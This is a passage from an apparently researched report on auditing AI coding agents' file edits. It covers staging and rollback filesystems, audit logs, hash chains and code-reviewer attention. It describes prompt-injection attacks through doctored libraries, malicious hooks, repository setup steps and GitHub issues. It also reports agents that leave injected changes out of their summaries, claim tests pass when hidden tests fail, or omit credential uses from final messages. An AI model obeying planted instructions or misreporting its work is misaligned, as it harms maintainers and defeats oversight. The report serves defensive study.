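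Novee also reported flaws in workflows that use Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The companies have issued fixes, but Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. The maintainers of those repositories have to check their configurations themselves.

A file can also change what an agent does later in the same task. NVIDIA's AI Red Team built a doctored software library that wrote a malicious AGENTS.md file when it detected Codex's environment. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the user's program and left the delay out of its pull request summary. OpenAI replied that this adds little to the existing risk, since a doctored library is dangerous anyway.

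OpenAI is right that whoever controls a library can already do harm when the library runs. But Codex wrote the delay, so to an auditor it looks like part of the agent's work. The delay is in the code, so a reviewer could still catch it by comparing the finished diff with the task. Waiting to check was a much bigger problem in the Copilot and Cursor cases, where the harm could happen before the review.

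### Files that run when a project opens

Some files take effect the next time someone opens the project. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examines what can run after a user tells a coding agent to trust a folder but before they type a request. The best-known route is a hook, a command that the harness runs at set points in a session. In one real case, three malicious packages installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever someone reopened an affected project.

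OpenAI has gradually tightened Codex's handling of hooks. Since version 0.122.0, Codex hasn't loaded hooks from untrusted projects. Version 0.129.0 began to record a fingerprint of each hook's exact definition and to skip the hook until the user has reviewed it. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at start-up. But the fingerprint doesn't cover the scripts that a hook refers to, so if an agent edits one of those scripts, the user's earlier approval still applies.

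Datadog Security Labs then found a way in each product to run code without a hook. A project's Codex configuration could start a local tool server, a helper program that gives the agent extra tools, as soon as the project opened. In Claude Code, a project's settings could make the harness's start-up checks run a program stored in the repository. Neither method needed a reply from the model or the user's approval of a command.

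These tests used repositories that were already malicious when the user first opened them. They didn't cover whether an agent could be manipulated into writing the same files, and Claude Code's protected paths would now make that somewhat harder. But if an agent did write one, a user who closed the session and reopened the project later would run the code before reading the diff. The trust prompt wouldn't protect them, because they would already have trusted the folder.

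Datadog recommends treating the decision to trust a project like running its setup script, and opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. It also warns that searching for suspicious settings can't prove a project safe, since any program may have a setting that makes it run something.

### Harm that leaves nothing in the diff

In all the cases so far, a changed file remains for the reviewer to find, but an attack can also leave the project's files unchanged. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for investigating security flaws in AI systems. A coding agent read the ordinary-looking setup instructions of an unfamiliar repository, ran into an error that the attacker had planned, and took the recommended step to fix it. That step fetched harmful code from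 outside and ran it, which gave the attacker control of a command line with the developer's privileges.

The harmful code was never in the repository, so neither a code review nor an automatic scan of the files could find it. The agent never saw it either. A diff taken afterwards might contain nothing, or only the routine effects of installing a package. Even if the maintainer deleted the whole project, the attacker would still have any passwords or keys they had copied.

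Checking every file edit in advance would not have prevented the damage, which came from a command. Checking the command might not have helped much either. Auto mode blocks commands that openly download and run code, but here the agent ran what looked like a routine initialisation step. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* reports 0DIN's advice that agents should show what a command will execute, not just its text. That is difficult when the code arrives only while the command is running. Limits on which servers the agent can reach and which secrets it can read would apply even if nobody understood the command.

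This is one demonstration, and the report of it gives no success rate.

### Keeping edits in a copy until someone approves them

One reply is to keep the review at the end but prevent the edits from taking effect until then. The harness gives the agent a copy of the files, and the changes reach the real ones only after the user accepts them. GitHub Agentic Workflows does something similar by holding the agent's patch in a separate job.

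*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* introduces YoloFS, a filesystem for Linux that applies the idea to everything the agent can reach, including files outside the project. It works as follows:

1. The agent's commands run on a view of the whole disk. When a command changes a file, YoloFS stores the new contents separately and leaves the original alone.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed, deleted or renamed.
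3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.
4. At the end, the user reviews the net changes, then commits them to the real disk, discards them or leaves them for later. The agent can't commit its own changes.

For each changed path, a map in memory points to a stored copy, to a file on the real disk, or to nothing if the agent deleted the path. Renaming a huge file therefore changes one entry in the map and copies no data.

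Reading a secret is different because nobody can undo it. YoloFS handles this with rules on paths. If a command tries to read a file that no rule covers, such as a private key in the user's home folder, YoloFS pauses the command and prompts the user. The prompt shows the file and the operation, so the user doesn't have to work out what a long command might touch.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, without telling the agent to look for damage. For example, a formatting tool deleted documentation, and a packaging step deleted the source code. Some commands were readable scripts, while others hid their effects behind several layers of files or in compiled programs.

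Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other one. Codex asked for permission every time, but its prompts didn't show the hidden effects. With YoloFS, Claude Code detected the damage and undid it in 8 tasks. In the other three, it saw the changes but accepted them as normal for the task. A deployment script had deleted the source folder after copying it, and two other commands had overwritten configuration files.

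Those three cases matter most to an auditor because the agent had a full list of the changes and still approved them. YoloFS protected the real files, but the user still had to notice the problem in the final review to keep them safe, and the test didn't measure whether users would. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and the test included no outside text written to mislead the agent. An agent that has accepted a planted instruction may well treat the resulting edit as part of its task, much as Claude Code did with the deleted folder.

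A second test covered 112 routine file operations, such as copying or deleting a file, to check whether the extra protection interfered with them.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | User decisions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions from Claude Code without reducing the share of tasks completed, though Codex did as well without it. Each task was a single operation, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform over a day's programming. The tests also used a simulated user who accepted every request and chose not to be asked again, which real users may not do.

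Staging would have limited several of the attacks described above. An editor running outside the agent's view reads the real disk, so it wouldn't load a setting that exists only in the staged copy. A new hook wouldn't run when the user reopened the project, unless the user had committed it. But the agent's own commands read the staged files, so if the agent changed the lockfile and then installed the packages, the doctored package could still run during the session. YoloFS would hold back the package's changes to files but not its messages to other computers, which the researchers leave to other defences.

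### Snapshots and rollback

Rollback lets the edits happen and restores an earlier state if they turn out badly. It can restore only what the snapshot captured, and the harness can take a snapshot after every command only if each one takes little time and storage.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) argues that improvised methods, such as Git's stash command or a temporary folder, are slow and can't capture every change to the filesystem. It proposes BranchFS, which gives each attempt at a task its own branch of the files. Several attempts can run at once, and the first to commit invalidates the others. Creating a branch takes less than 350 microseconds, and committing a small change takes less than a millisecond.

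A filesystem can take snapshots quickly and still slow down the work between them. In a test by the developers of YoloFS, which competes with BranchFS, BranchFS cut the speed of writing a 1-gigabyte staged file in sequence by 85%, while YoloFS cut it by 2%. Most source code files are far smaller, so the difference might not be noticeable when an agent edits small text files.

Programs that are still running cause a harder problem. If the agent has started a server and the harness then rolls back the files, the server may still hold a discarded version open and write it back. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a filesystem layer that prevents this. After a rollback, an open file that also exists in the restored state switches to the restored version. If the file existed only in the discarded state, the program can keep using a hidden copy, but the file doesn't reappear in the project. The alternative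 is to restart the agent's worker process, which took between 0.4 and 17 seconds in the tests. DeltaBox takes the same time to switch to a snapshot however far back it is.

Restoring AGENTS.md doesn't remove the altered text from the context window of an agent that has already read it. A maintainer who wants the file to stay restored should also end that session and start a new one from the clean files.

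A rollback can also destroy evidence, since older snapshot systems discard everything that came after the restored point. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can still see what went wrong. Neither kind of system can withdraw a message that has left the machine.

### Checking some files immediately

A simpler approach doesn't require a new filesystem. The harness checks an edit immediately if something will act on the file automatically, and leaves all other edits for the final review. Claude Code's protected paths work this way, and a stricter mode for automated runs refuses writes to them outright.

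This keeps interruptions rare, because most programming tasks don't involve shell or editor settings. But someone has to know in advance which files take effect automatically, and Datadog's results suggest this is hard even for the companies that make the agents.

When to check a change can depend on the file. In the date fix, the maintainer would want to approve the AGENTS.md edit before any agent reads it, the lockfile before the next install, and the workflow before anyone pushes it. The edits to src/dates.py and its test can wait for the finished diff if the agent runs the tests in a sandbox with no secrets and no open network connection. Without the sandbox, the maintainer would want to check those two files before the tests run, because running a test executes whatever the agent has written in it.

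## Whether the record shows what really happened

Suppose the maintainer has rejected the unexplained line in AGENTS.md and wants to know where it came from. If a stranger's issue prompted it, the next agent to read that issue may write the same line again. The diff contains only the change, so the maintainer has to check the audit trail, the stored record of what the user asked for, what the agent read, did and changed, and who approved the changes.

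### From a changed line to its cause

A reviewer should be able to start at a changed line and work backwards, so the record must identify the exact version of every text and file involved. It can do this with hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and in practice two different files never produce the same string.

A record of the AGENTS.md edit might look like this. The entries are invented, and the hashes are cut to four characters.

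| Part of the record | Entry | What it tells the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Maintainer, 10:02: "Dates should appear correctly in every user's time zone. See issue 412." | Nobody asked for a change to AGENTS.md |
| Versions | Exact model and harness versions, and a hash of the starting prompt | Which set-up to use when trying to reproduce the edit |
| Items read | Step 3: issue 412, from a newcomer's account, hash 7c1e, copy stored. Step 6: src/dates.py, from the repository, hash 52b8 | What could have influenced the agent |
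| Tool call | Step 31: edit tool, AGENTS.md, two lines added | When and how the agent made the change |
| File hashes | AGENTS.md: a41f before step 31, d90b after | Whether this step produced the version in the diff |
| Approval | None, because a standing rule allows edits inside the project | No person saw the edit before it happened |

The reviewer first looks for the step that left AGENTS.md with its current hash, which is step 31. Nothing the agent read after that step can have caused the edit. If the stored copy of issue 412 contains an instruction to add the same line, the issue is very likely the source. The record still can't rule out that the agent would have written the line anyway. The live tracing methods described earlier address that question.

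The record needs a copy of the issue as well as its hash, because whoever wrote the issue can edit or delete it later. The hash would show that the text had changed, but nobody can recover the old text from it.

A drawback of keeping copies is that the log will contain any secrets the agent came across. In the tests for *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, one agent listed its environment settings and printed four companies' API keys, which the set-up had exposed by accident. A log of that command's full output would contain all four keys.

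In the same tests, the agents' records didn't always show which model version was used. Codex's run record omitted the model, so the researcher had to find it in separate session files. OpenCode, an open-source agent, ran under a model alias, and its output didn't show which model the alias referred to that day. Gemini CLI recorded two different models within single steps.

### Changes that the tool log leaves out

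The harness logs the tool calls it carries out. A call to the edit tool includes the file's name, but a shell command may not. If the agent had changed AGENTS.md by running a script, the log might contain only the script's name. This is probably one reason Goel and colleagues couldn't trace some code to a recorded edit. A command can also change files outside the project, such as a start-up file in the user's home folder, and those changes won't appear in the project's diff either.

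File-integrity monitoring finds such changes without relying on the tool log. Gene Kim and Gene Spafford built an early and influential tool of this kind, Tripwire, at Purdue University in 1992, to detect intruders who had altered system files. It works in three steps:

1. An administrator lists the files to watch and the properties that matter.
2. Tripwire stores each file's hash, size, owner and permissions in a database.
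3. On a later run, it computes these again and reports every difference.

An auditor can run the second step before the agent starts and the third when it stops, covering the home folder as well as the project. A harness that already takes snapshots for rollback can compare those instead. Both methods detect changes regardless of which program made them. The database has to be somewhere the agent can't write, or a misled agent could update it to match the altered files.

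The comparison misses a file that the agent changed and then restored between the two runs. It also can't identify which program made a change. Nor can it detect that a program read a file, which matters in a case like Ghostcommit.

Operating-system logs can show which process opened a file. Linux's audit system, for example, can record each time a file is opened, along with the process's number and its parent's. Suppose the tool log records that the agent ran a formatting script at 10:09. The system log might show that the harness started process 5120 at that moment, and that 5120 opened AGENTS.md for writing. The integrity check shows that the file's hash changed. The reviewer needs all three records to connect the agent's step with the altered file.

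Security researchers have used system logs to reconstruct break-ins since at least 2003, and later systems divided long-running processes into smaller units, according to *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026). An agent's harness needs to be divided in the same way, because one process may read the issue at step 3 and write AGENTS.md at step 31. Otherwise, the log connects every write to everything the process has read, which resembles the label explosion described earlier. A log on the user's machine also leaves out whatever the agent changes on other computers.

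If a subagent reads the issue and returns a summary, the main agent's record may contain the summary but not the stranger's text. Each subagent's record therefore needs a link to the call that started it. Claude Code's tracing, a beta feature, provides this link by placing a subagent's actions under the main agent's tool call.

Agents can also pass work to each other through files. In one incident that Cai and colleagues examined, a planning agent in MetaGPT, a system of cooperating agents, wrote a specification for a second agent to implement, but the second agent read a version that an attacker had compromised. If the attacker altered the file after the first agent wrote it, a hash taken when it was written would not have matched one taken when the second agent read it.

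### What a hash chain proves

A complete record is still of little use if someone can rewrite it afterwards. A hash chain makes rewriting detectable by including the previous hash in each new one. Let r₁, r₂, …, rₙ be the records in order, H the hash function, and h₀ a fixed starting value. Then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ),

where ‖ means that the two are joined end to end.

Suppose the session has 40 records, and r₃ records the agent reading issue 412. Deleting r₃, or changing the account name in it, changes every hash from h₃ to h₄₀. If the maintainer kept a copy of h₄₀ on another machine, anyone can recompute the chain and see that the final hash no longer matches the copy. This shows only that something changed. To find the first altered record, they would also need copies of the earlier hashes.

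A hash-chained log needs a copy on another machine, because someone who controls the whole log can change a record and recalculate every later hash to make the chain consistent again. They can also delete the most recent records, since the remaining ones still form a valid chain. Git's history works in a similar way, with each commit's hash covering its parent's. A force push can replace that history with another that looks just as valid, and only someone with an older copy can tell.

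An intact hash chain shows only that the records haven't changed since the maintainer saved the last hash. It doesn't show whether the harness logged every file the script wrote, or whether the entries were true when they were recorded. The log should therefore come from a program that the agent can't influence.

A service's log can miss what an agent tried to do. In one run in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a filter between the agents and a test service blocked all seven requests that OpenCode sent for a forbidden, destructive operation. The requests never reached the service, so its log contained none of them. An auditor with only that log would have had no evidence that OpenCode had tried the operation.

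### What the tools record

Claude Code and Codex can both send session records to a log server that the user's organisation runs. They use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this kind of data. *Codex Telemetry* says that Codex sends nothing by default, and Claude Code's export also needs to be configured.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Text left out by default | Text left out by default |
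| Tool calls | One record per result, with inputs and contents only if switched on | Tool, arguments, success and output |
| Approvals | The decision, the permission mode and any classifier verdict | The decision, and whether it came from the user or a setting |
| Linking records | A sequence number within the session and an ID for each request | An ID for the conversation and for each tool call |

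*Codex CLI Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) adds that Codex's records include the model and program version, and that the first record lists the approval policy, sandbox settings and connected tool servers. This covers most of the "versions" row in the sample record. The documented fields for a Codex tool result don't include file hashes, so the auditor has to collect those separately.

The monitoring company Last9 explains that all the events from one Claude Code request share an ID, so an auditor can put the sequence back together. Panther, which sells security monitoring, documents a counter that orders the events within a session. A gap in the counter, such as events 57 and 59 arriving without 58, also shows that a record was lost or removed.

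Claude Code's traces have gaps even with every option switched on. According to Anthropic, they save no output from a tool call that fails, and by default they cut long content at 60 kilobytes and note the original length. They also save no content when the agent reads an image. In the Ghostcommit case, the trace could show that the agent had opened the image but not the instructions inside it, so an auditor would need a copy of the image itself.

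A project's settings file can turn off one of Claude Code's exports unless an administrator has locked the setting, but it can't turn an export on or redirect it to another server. A bad edit to that file could leave the next session without a log, so the exports should be configured in settings that the project can't override.

Vaughan reports that in April 2026, Codex exported no telemetry when another program used it as a tool server. An agent that delegated work to Codex this way would have had no telemetry from that subagent.

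The record may also not identify the person responsible. When people use Claude from a shared Slack channel, it works under the organisation's identity, and Anthropic warns against using the user fields to work out who made the request. An approval record from such a session might show that someone approved an edit, but not who.

GitHub's cloud agent keeps a log of each session that a reviewer can open from the pull request. Agent Trace, a draft format that Cursor published in January 2026, records whether a person or a model wrote a given range of lines and can link those lines to the conversation that produced them. A reviewer can use that link to get quickly from a line of code to the session, but still needs the session's log to see what the agent read and who approved the change.

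### Tracing a delay to a GitHub issue

Cai and colleagues tried to trace eight attacks on five agent programs back to where the harmful text first entered. In one attack, SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, read a GitHub issue containing invisible instructions and added a 10,000-second delay before the target software displayed its interface.

The session log showed that the task came from a GitHub issue and that the agent's patch contained the delay. It didn't show which function in SWE-agent's own code had brought the issue in. To find it, the researchers used their tool, Origin, which maps how data can move through a program's source code:

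1. The analyst asked which functions could carry outside content into the model's prompt and from there into an action. Origin returned 47, of which 26 needed a look.
2. A search of the function names for "github" led to the call that fetches an issue. Another name led to the function that applies the finished patch.
3. The analyst asked whether data could travel from the first to the second. Origin found one path, which ran through 21 functions.

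The method identified the correct entry point in all eight incidents. Cai and colleagues also gave three existing code-analysis tools the correct answers in advance, and the tools confirmed them in one of 24 attempts.

The path alone is weak evidence about what happened in this session. It exists in SWE-agent's code, so a harmless patch written for a harmless issue would have the same path. The log and the patch suggested that this particular issue was to blame. Origin is more useful for showing developers where to add a log entry or a filter, so that the next incident is easier to trace.

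Origin is also designed for programs whose code fixes the order of the steps. Cai and colleagues exclude agents whose model chooses each next tool, which is how Claude Code and Codex work. SWE-agent's model also chooses tools in a loop, but the program fetched the issue before the loop began and applied the patch after it ended. If the agent had found the instructions on a web page halfway through the task, source code analysis couldn't have identified the tool call that brought them in. For most coding agents, the auditor therefore depends on a log of each item the agent read.

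### Whether the agent's own account can be trusted

When the log has little detail, the quickest source is the agent's own account of its work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* compared such accounts with the results of hidden tests in 504 steps by four agents. In 209 of those steps, the agent claimed to have completed the task, but in 11 of the 209, fewer than half of the hidden tests passed.

All 11 steps came from Codex, working with a file of project rules. One rule required a special key on requests that a program might send twice, such as payments. Codex added this requirement to parts of the program not mentioned in the task, then reported that all tests passed. The tests it had run did pass, so a reviewer who reran them would have got the same result. Only tests that the agent hadn't written revealed the problem. The 11 steps don't give a reliable rate because they came from only four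 small repositories, and one person built the tests and did all the scoring.

Some final messages also left out actions that a reviewer would want to know about. OpenCode reached the test service nine times using an access credential it had found in the project, and its final message omitted three of those uses.

The author also gave each message up to three points for stating what the user had authorised, what the agent had done and what it had checked. Average scores in ordinary tasks were between 1.76 and 1.89. Messages were weakest at stating what the user had authorised. A program had provisionally awarded 64 points for this, but the author removed 27 because the statements wouldn't have been acceptable in an audit report.

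An agent may also fail to mention an attack. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted code in 20 real repositories, designed to send a secret to a stand-in for an attacker's server. They then gave coding agents ordinary tasks and used a model to judge whether the agent had raised an alert in each session.

| Task | Agent raised an alert | Alert rate when it had read the poisoned file | Attack succeeded |
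|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing an environment | 30.9% | 35.7% | 29.6% |
| Running tests | 8.2% | 11.3% | 44.7% |

Zhu and colleagues think the task changes how the agent treats the file. The agent inspects the configuration when it prepares an environment but treats test files as code to execute when it runs tests. The comparison is imperfect because the poisoned file was a build configuration in one task and a test file in the other. The attack also stole data rather than altering the project's code, so alert rates for bad edits could differ.

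These figures show that an auditor can conclude little from the absence of an alert. Suppose a repository has a 10% chance of containing such an attack, and the agent never raises a false alarm. The chance falls only to 9.3% if the agent runs the tests without raising an alert, and to 7.1% if it prepares an environment without raising one. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more alerts but didn't clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the alert came after the code had run.

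An agent can also notice something suspicious and leave it out of its message to the user. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, tested this with instruction files, similar to AGENTS.md, that presented removing safety checks as good engineering. Claude Code and OpenCode, which ran with two different models, each completed 36 programming tasks with and without such files.

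Claude Code mentioned the file in about two-thirds of its final messages. In one, it explained that it had left out certain checks, following an instruction in the project's file, and warned that malformed input could still cause a fault. That is close to what a reviewer needs. OpenCode mentioned the file almost only in its reasoning, the text the model produces before it answers. In 18 sessions the model called the file an attack in its reasoning, but it named the file in only four of those sessions' final messages.

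Detecting the attack didn't reliably protect the code. In one session, DeepSeek's model labeled the file adversarial and decided to ignore it, but still wrote insecure code. It wrote secure code for the same task without the file. The file may not have caused the difference. The researchers ran each task only once per condition, and across all the tests, the malicious files changed the share of secure results by −8 to +6 percentage points, which is within the range of chance.

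For the same reason, an agent's statement that it followed a file doesn't show that the file changed its code. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend that agents use the final message to name every instruction file that shaped a patch and report any suspicions about those files. Until agents do this, an auditor should also read their reasoning, although Claude Code's session record contains only a summary of it. If the reasoning behind the AGENTS.md edit mentions issue 412, the maintainer knows which stored text to read first.

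## Whether reviewers notice the wrong change in a diff

A record of the agent's work is most useful once someone suspects that a change is wrong. All five views leave some changes for a person to judge, so the outcome depends on what that person notices. Some reviewers may not look at the changes at all. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 56% of developers said they inspect diffs when reviewing an agent's code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents produce.

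### Review anchoring

OWASP's term "review anchoring" describes reviewers who look for the change they asked for and miss the rest. In the date fix, a maintainer checking whether dates now appear correctly might read src/dates.py closely, run the new test, and scroll past the build workflow because it has nothing to do with dates. OWASP calls this the most common review failure in work with coding agents, but cites no data.

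Some indirect evidence comes from controlled experiments in which researchers plant a flaw in a code change and count how many reviewers find it. In the three experiments below, people, not agents, wrote the code, and each flaw was part of the feature under review, so reviewers had every reason to read the flawed code. The results therefore don't measure how often reviewers miss an unrelated edit in another file.

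### How often reviewers find a planted flaw

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people a change of about 140 lines to review. Eighty of them got a version that allowed SQL injection, and the other 66 got one that accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could gain by entering a negative number.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, planted two security flaws in one change and tested whether 150 reviewers were more likely to find them when told to look for security problems than when just asked to review the code. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people to review five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped the two files for about half the reviewers.

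| Experiment | Planted flaw | Condition | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | SQL injection | Ordinary review | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| | Unchecked quantity | Ordinary review | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | Error message containing sensitive data | Ordinary review | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| | | Told to look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| | Outdated method of protecting passwords | Ordinary review | 7 of 33 (21%) |
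| | | Told to look for security problems | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Fregnan and colleagues | Discount rule that skips one case | File shown first | 34 of 56 (61%) |
| | | File shown last | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| | Missing "break" statement | File shown first | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| | | File shown last | 24 of 56 (43%) |

In the 2021 experiment, the researchers then warned reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming its type or location. Of the 80 reviewers who had missed it, 20 found it on a second look and 60 still missed it.

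The instruction in the 2022 experiment made a much bigger difference, which suggests that many reviewers could recognise the flaws but weren't looking for them. Two other groups received both the instruction and a security checklist, which for one group was written for that change, but they did no better than the group with the instruction alone. Even with the instruction, about half the reviewers missed the error message. It's unclear how long such an instruction would keep working if a maintainer saw it on every pull request.

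### How file order and diff size affect attention

File order clearly mattered for only one of the two bugs in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, and the difference for the other, a missing "break", could be due to chance. Still, reviewers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes, compared with 6.1 for the last. When asked about each bug, about three-quarters of the reviewers thought its position hadn't affected whether they found it.

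GitHub lists changed files alphabetically by path. This helps reviewers notice the build workflow in the date fix, because its folder name starts with a dot and so comes before the others. A lockfile named uv.lock, like the one in the Trail of Bits demonstration, would usually be near the end.

Reviewers also pay less attention to each file in a larger diff. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) studied 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 GitHub projects. Each additional file reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate is constant, going from five files to twenty cuts the odds by about three-quarters. An agent's harmless edits to other files could therefore make a harmful edit less likely to get a comment.

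But fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed bugs. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next change to it was part of a bug fix. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth position had one. The measure is crude, since it counts more than half of all files as buggy. The rate was lowest in pull requests with about ten files and higher in those with two or three, perhaps because so few files gave reviewers too little context. These are correlations, so they don't show that splitting or reordering a diff would prevent bugs.

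Other studies suggest that a better order can help. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) found that people reviewing code for the programming environment IntelliJ IDEA also commented more on files near the top. Sorting files by how much they had changed placed the problematic ones better than alphabetical order did. In a test described in *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), 29 expert reviewers left 23% more comments and better identified the files that needed attention when a tool reordered the files. In an experiment described in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), reviewers found more defects in the tests when they saw them first, and no fewer in the main code. Showing tests first could help people review changes by agents, which sometimes weaken or delete tests.

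### When the description is reassuring

The three experiments with planted flaws didn't vary the description of the change, so they don't show how much a reassuring description misleads people. Gong and colleagues provide some evidence from agents' real pull requests, which took 3.5 times as long to merge when their descriptions seriously mismatched the code. But many of these mismatches were obvious. The researchers suggest quick checks for empty diffs, leftover template text and descriptions too short for the amount of code. These checks, like the researchers' score, would probably miss a single omitted line.

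The evidence for reviewer models is more direct. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were vulnerable, changing only the text around the code. For example, the prompt attributed the code either to a senior security engineer or to a newly hired junior developer. Their measure of how much verdicts shifted averaged 18.4% for the author's reputation, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 33.2% for how the prompt framed the task.

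With the alarming versions, the models flagged more safe code as well as more vulnerable code, and were no better at telling the two apart. They often called code vulnerable without identifying the flaw. The security instruction in the 2022 experiment may also have led reviewers to raise more false alarms, which the detection rates don't measure.

An attacker can also exploit this bias. Shahriar and colleagues forged the information that accompanied the code, which made models miss up to 97% of the vulnerabilities they had previously detected. Telling the models to ignore that information didn't prevent the attack. This is another reason to withhold the agent's description from a reviewer model, as Anthropic does with the agent's messages.

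### Evidence from agent-written code

OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's automated code reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex cloud, the version of its coding agent that runs on OpenAI's servers. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people.

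These figures show that a comment on specific code often gets a response, but not that the reviewer makes code secure, because they combine comments on every kind of fault and an author may change code in response to a mistaken comment. The 64% of pull requests without comments may have had nothing seriously wrong, or the reviewer may have missed something. OpenAI chose somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

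Response rates also depend on what researchers count. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions from people. Adoption is a stricter measure than OpenAI's, since an author can respond to a comment without adopting the suggested code.

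*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's attempt to direct attention more specifically to unrequested changes. The system infers the developer's intent from the conversation with the agent and related documents. A model then summarises the diff without seeing the agent's description, and another step compares the summary with the intent to give a "drift" score from 0 to 100. Harmful or clearly out-of-scope additions raise the score, but useful extras don't.

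Drift fell by 5.76 points more between versions when authors saw the score than when they didn't. This is weak evidence that the score caused the improvement, because authors chose whether to use the interface that displayed it, and the result wasn't statistically significant in a second test. The score would stay low if a summary described a doctored lockfile as a routine package update.

The system also highlights the parts of a diff that most need human attention. In about 10% of 208 diffs with known problems, at least one of its top five highlights was in the right place. It correctly judged that 58% of these diffs needed a comment. Even so, Meta lets authors merge some changes without a colleague's prior review if drift is low and the system highlights nothing. Maddila and colleagues report no defects attributed to these changes, but Meta reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of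 ordinary ones. At such low rates, a few cases could account for the difference.

A third approach is to show the diff as a map. Sahni (2026), in *Rasoi*, gave 12 developers a tool that displays how each of an agent's edits changes the structure of the code. The developers used it on their own projects for a week, and Sahni found that the maps helped them see whether changes stayed within scope. But nobody knows how many unexpected changes they missed, and a map of the program's structure probably wouldn't reveal a changed download address.

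### What a flag should contain

A flag costs the reviewer time even when it is right. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a review comment in a way that also fits flags:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Better detection improves the two probabilities, while better presentation mainly reduces the work of checking, because the reviewer doesn't have to search the diff and the session log for the relevant facts. A flag should therefore identify the file and the exact lines, give the reason the change was unexpected, and list any external text the agent had read before making it. It should also let the reviewer keep the change, revert it or ask about it.

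For the CI workflow in the date fix, the flag could look like this. The file name, step numbers and line numbers are invented.

| Part | Content of the flag |
|---|---|
| File | .github/workflows/tests.yml, edited at step 27 |
| Why it was unexpected | The request is about how dates appear to users. The date fix works without this edit. Only 1 of the last 20 commits that changed src/dates.py also changed this file. |
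| Possible effect | The build system will run the new command, which could access the project's secrets. |
| External text read earlier | Issue 412, from a newcomer's account, read at step 3. Open the stored copy. It is not known whether the issue caused this edit. |
| Exact lines | Line 18 sets the time zone for the tests. Lines 31 and 32 download a script from an address not used elsewhere in the project, then run it. |
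| Decision | Keep, revert or ask. The edit cannot be merged until someone decides. |

The table describes the three lines, but a real flag should show them exactly as the agent wrote them. The reviewer should be able to decide on each one separately, for instance by keeping the time-zone setting and reverting the download.

"Ask" should send the question to someone who knows the build system. The agent's own explanation isn't enough. The flag should not include a general verdict such as "probably safe", which could bias the reviewer before they read the lines.

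### Which advice has experimental support

Telling reviewers what kind of problem to look for has the most experimental support, so the sample flag mentions secrets instead of just marking the file as unusual. The same research suggests that adding a long checklist wouldn't help much.

Showing reviewers the exact lines also has reasonable support, since three-quarters of those who received only a general warning in 2021 still missed the flaw. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), reviewers who were given a list of every planted problem usually included all of them in their final reviews. But reviewers also kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised in another condition, many of them minor, so a reviewer may accept a false flag too easily. Studies of file order provide some support for moving flagged files to the top, though the effect varied between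 bugs.

Other parts of the design are based on practice or on reasoning about attacks. OWASP recommends highlighting every changed file and having CI flag unexpected changes to lockfiles, tests and build settings, but it cites no experiments. None of the experiments described here tested whether showing the external text helps a reviewer judge an edit, or whether three choices work better than two. The argument for showing that text is based on examples like the doctored lockfile.

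### Whether flags narrow the search

Supporters of flags expect them to make reviewers more alert. They can cite an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, which Fregnan and colleagues summarise. In that experiment, an existing comment about one bug reminded reviewers of a type of bug they didn't usually look for, and it didn't cause them to overlook other kinds.

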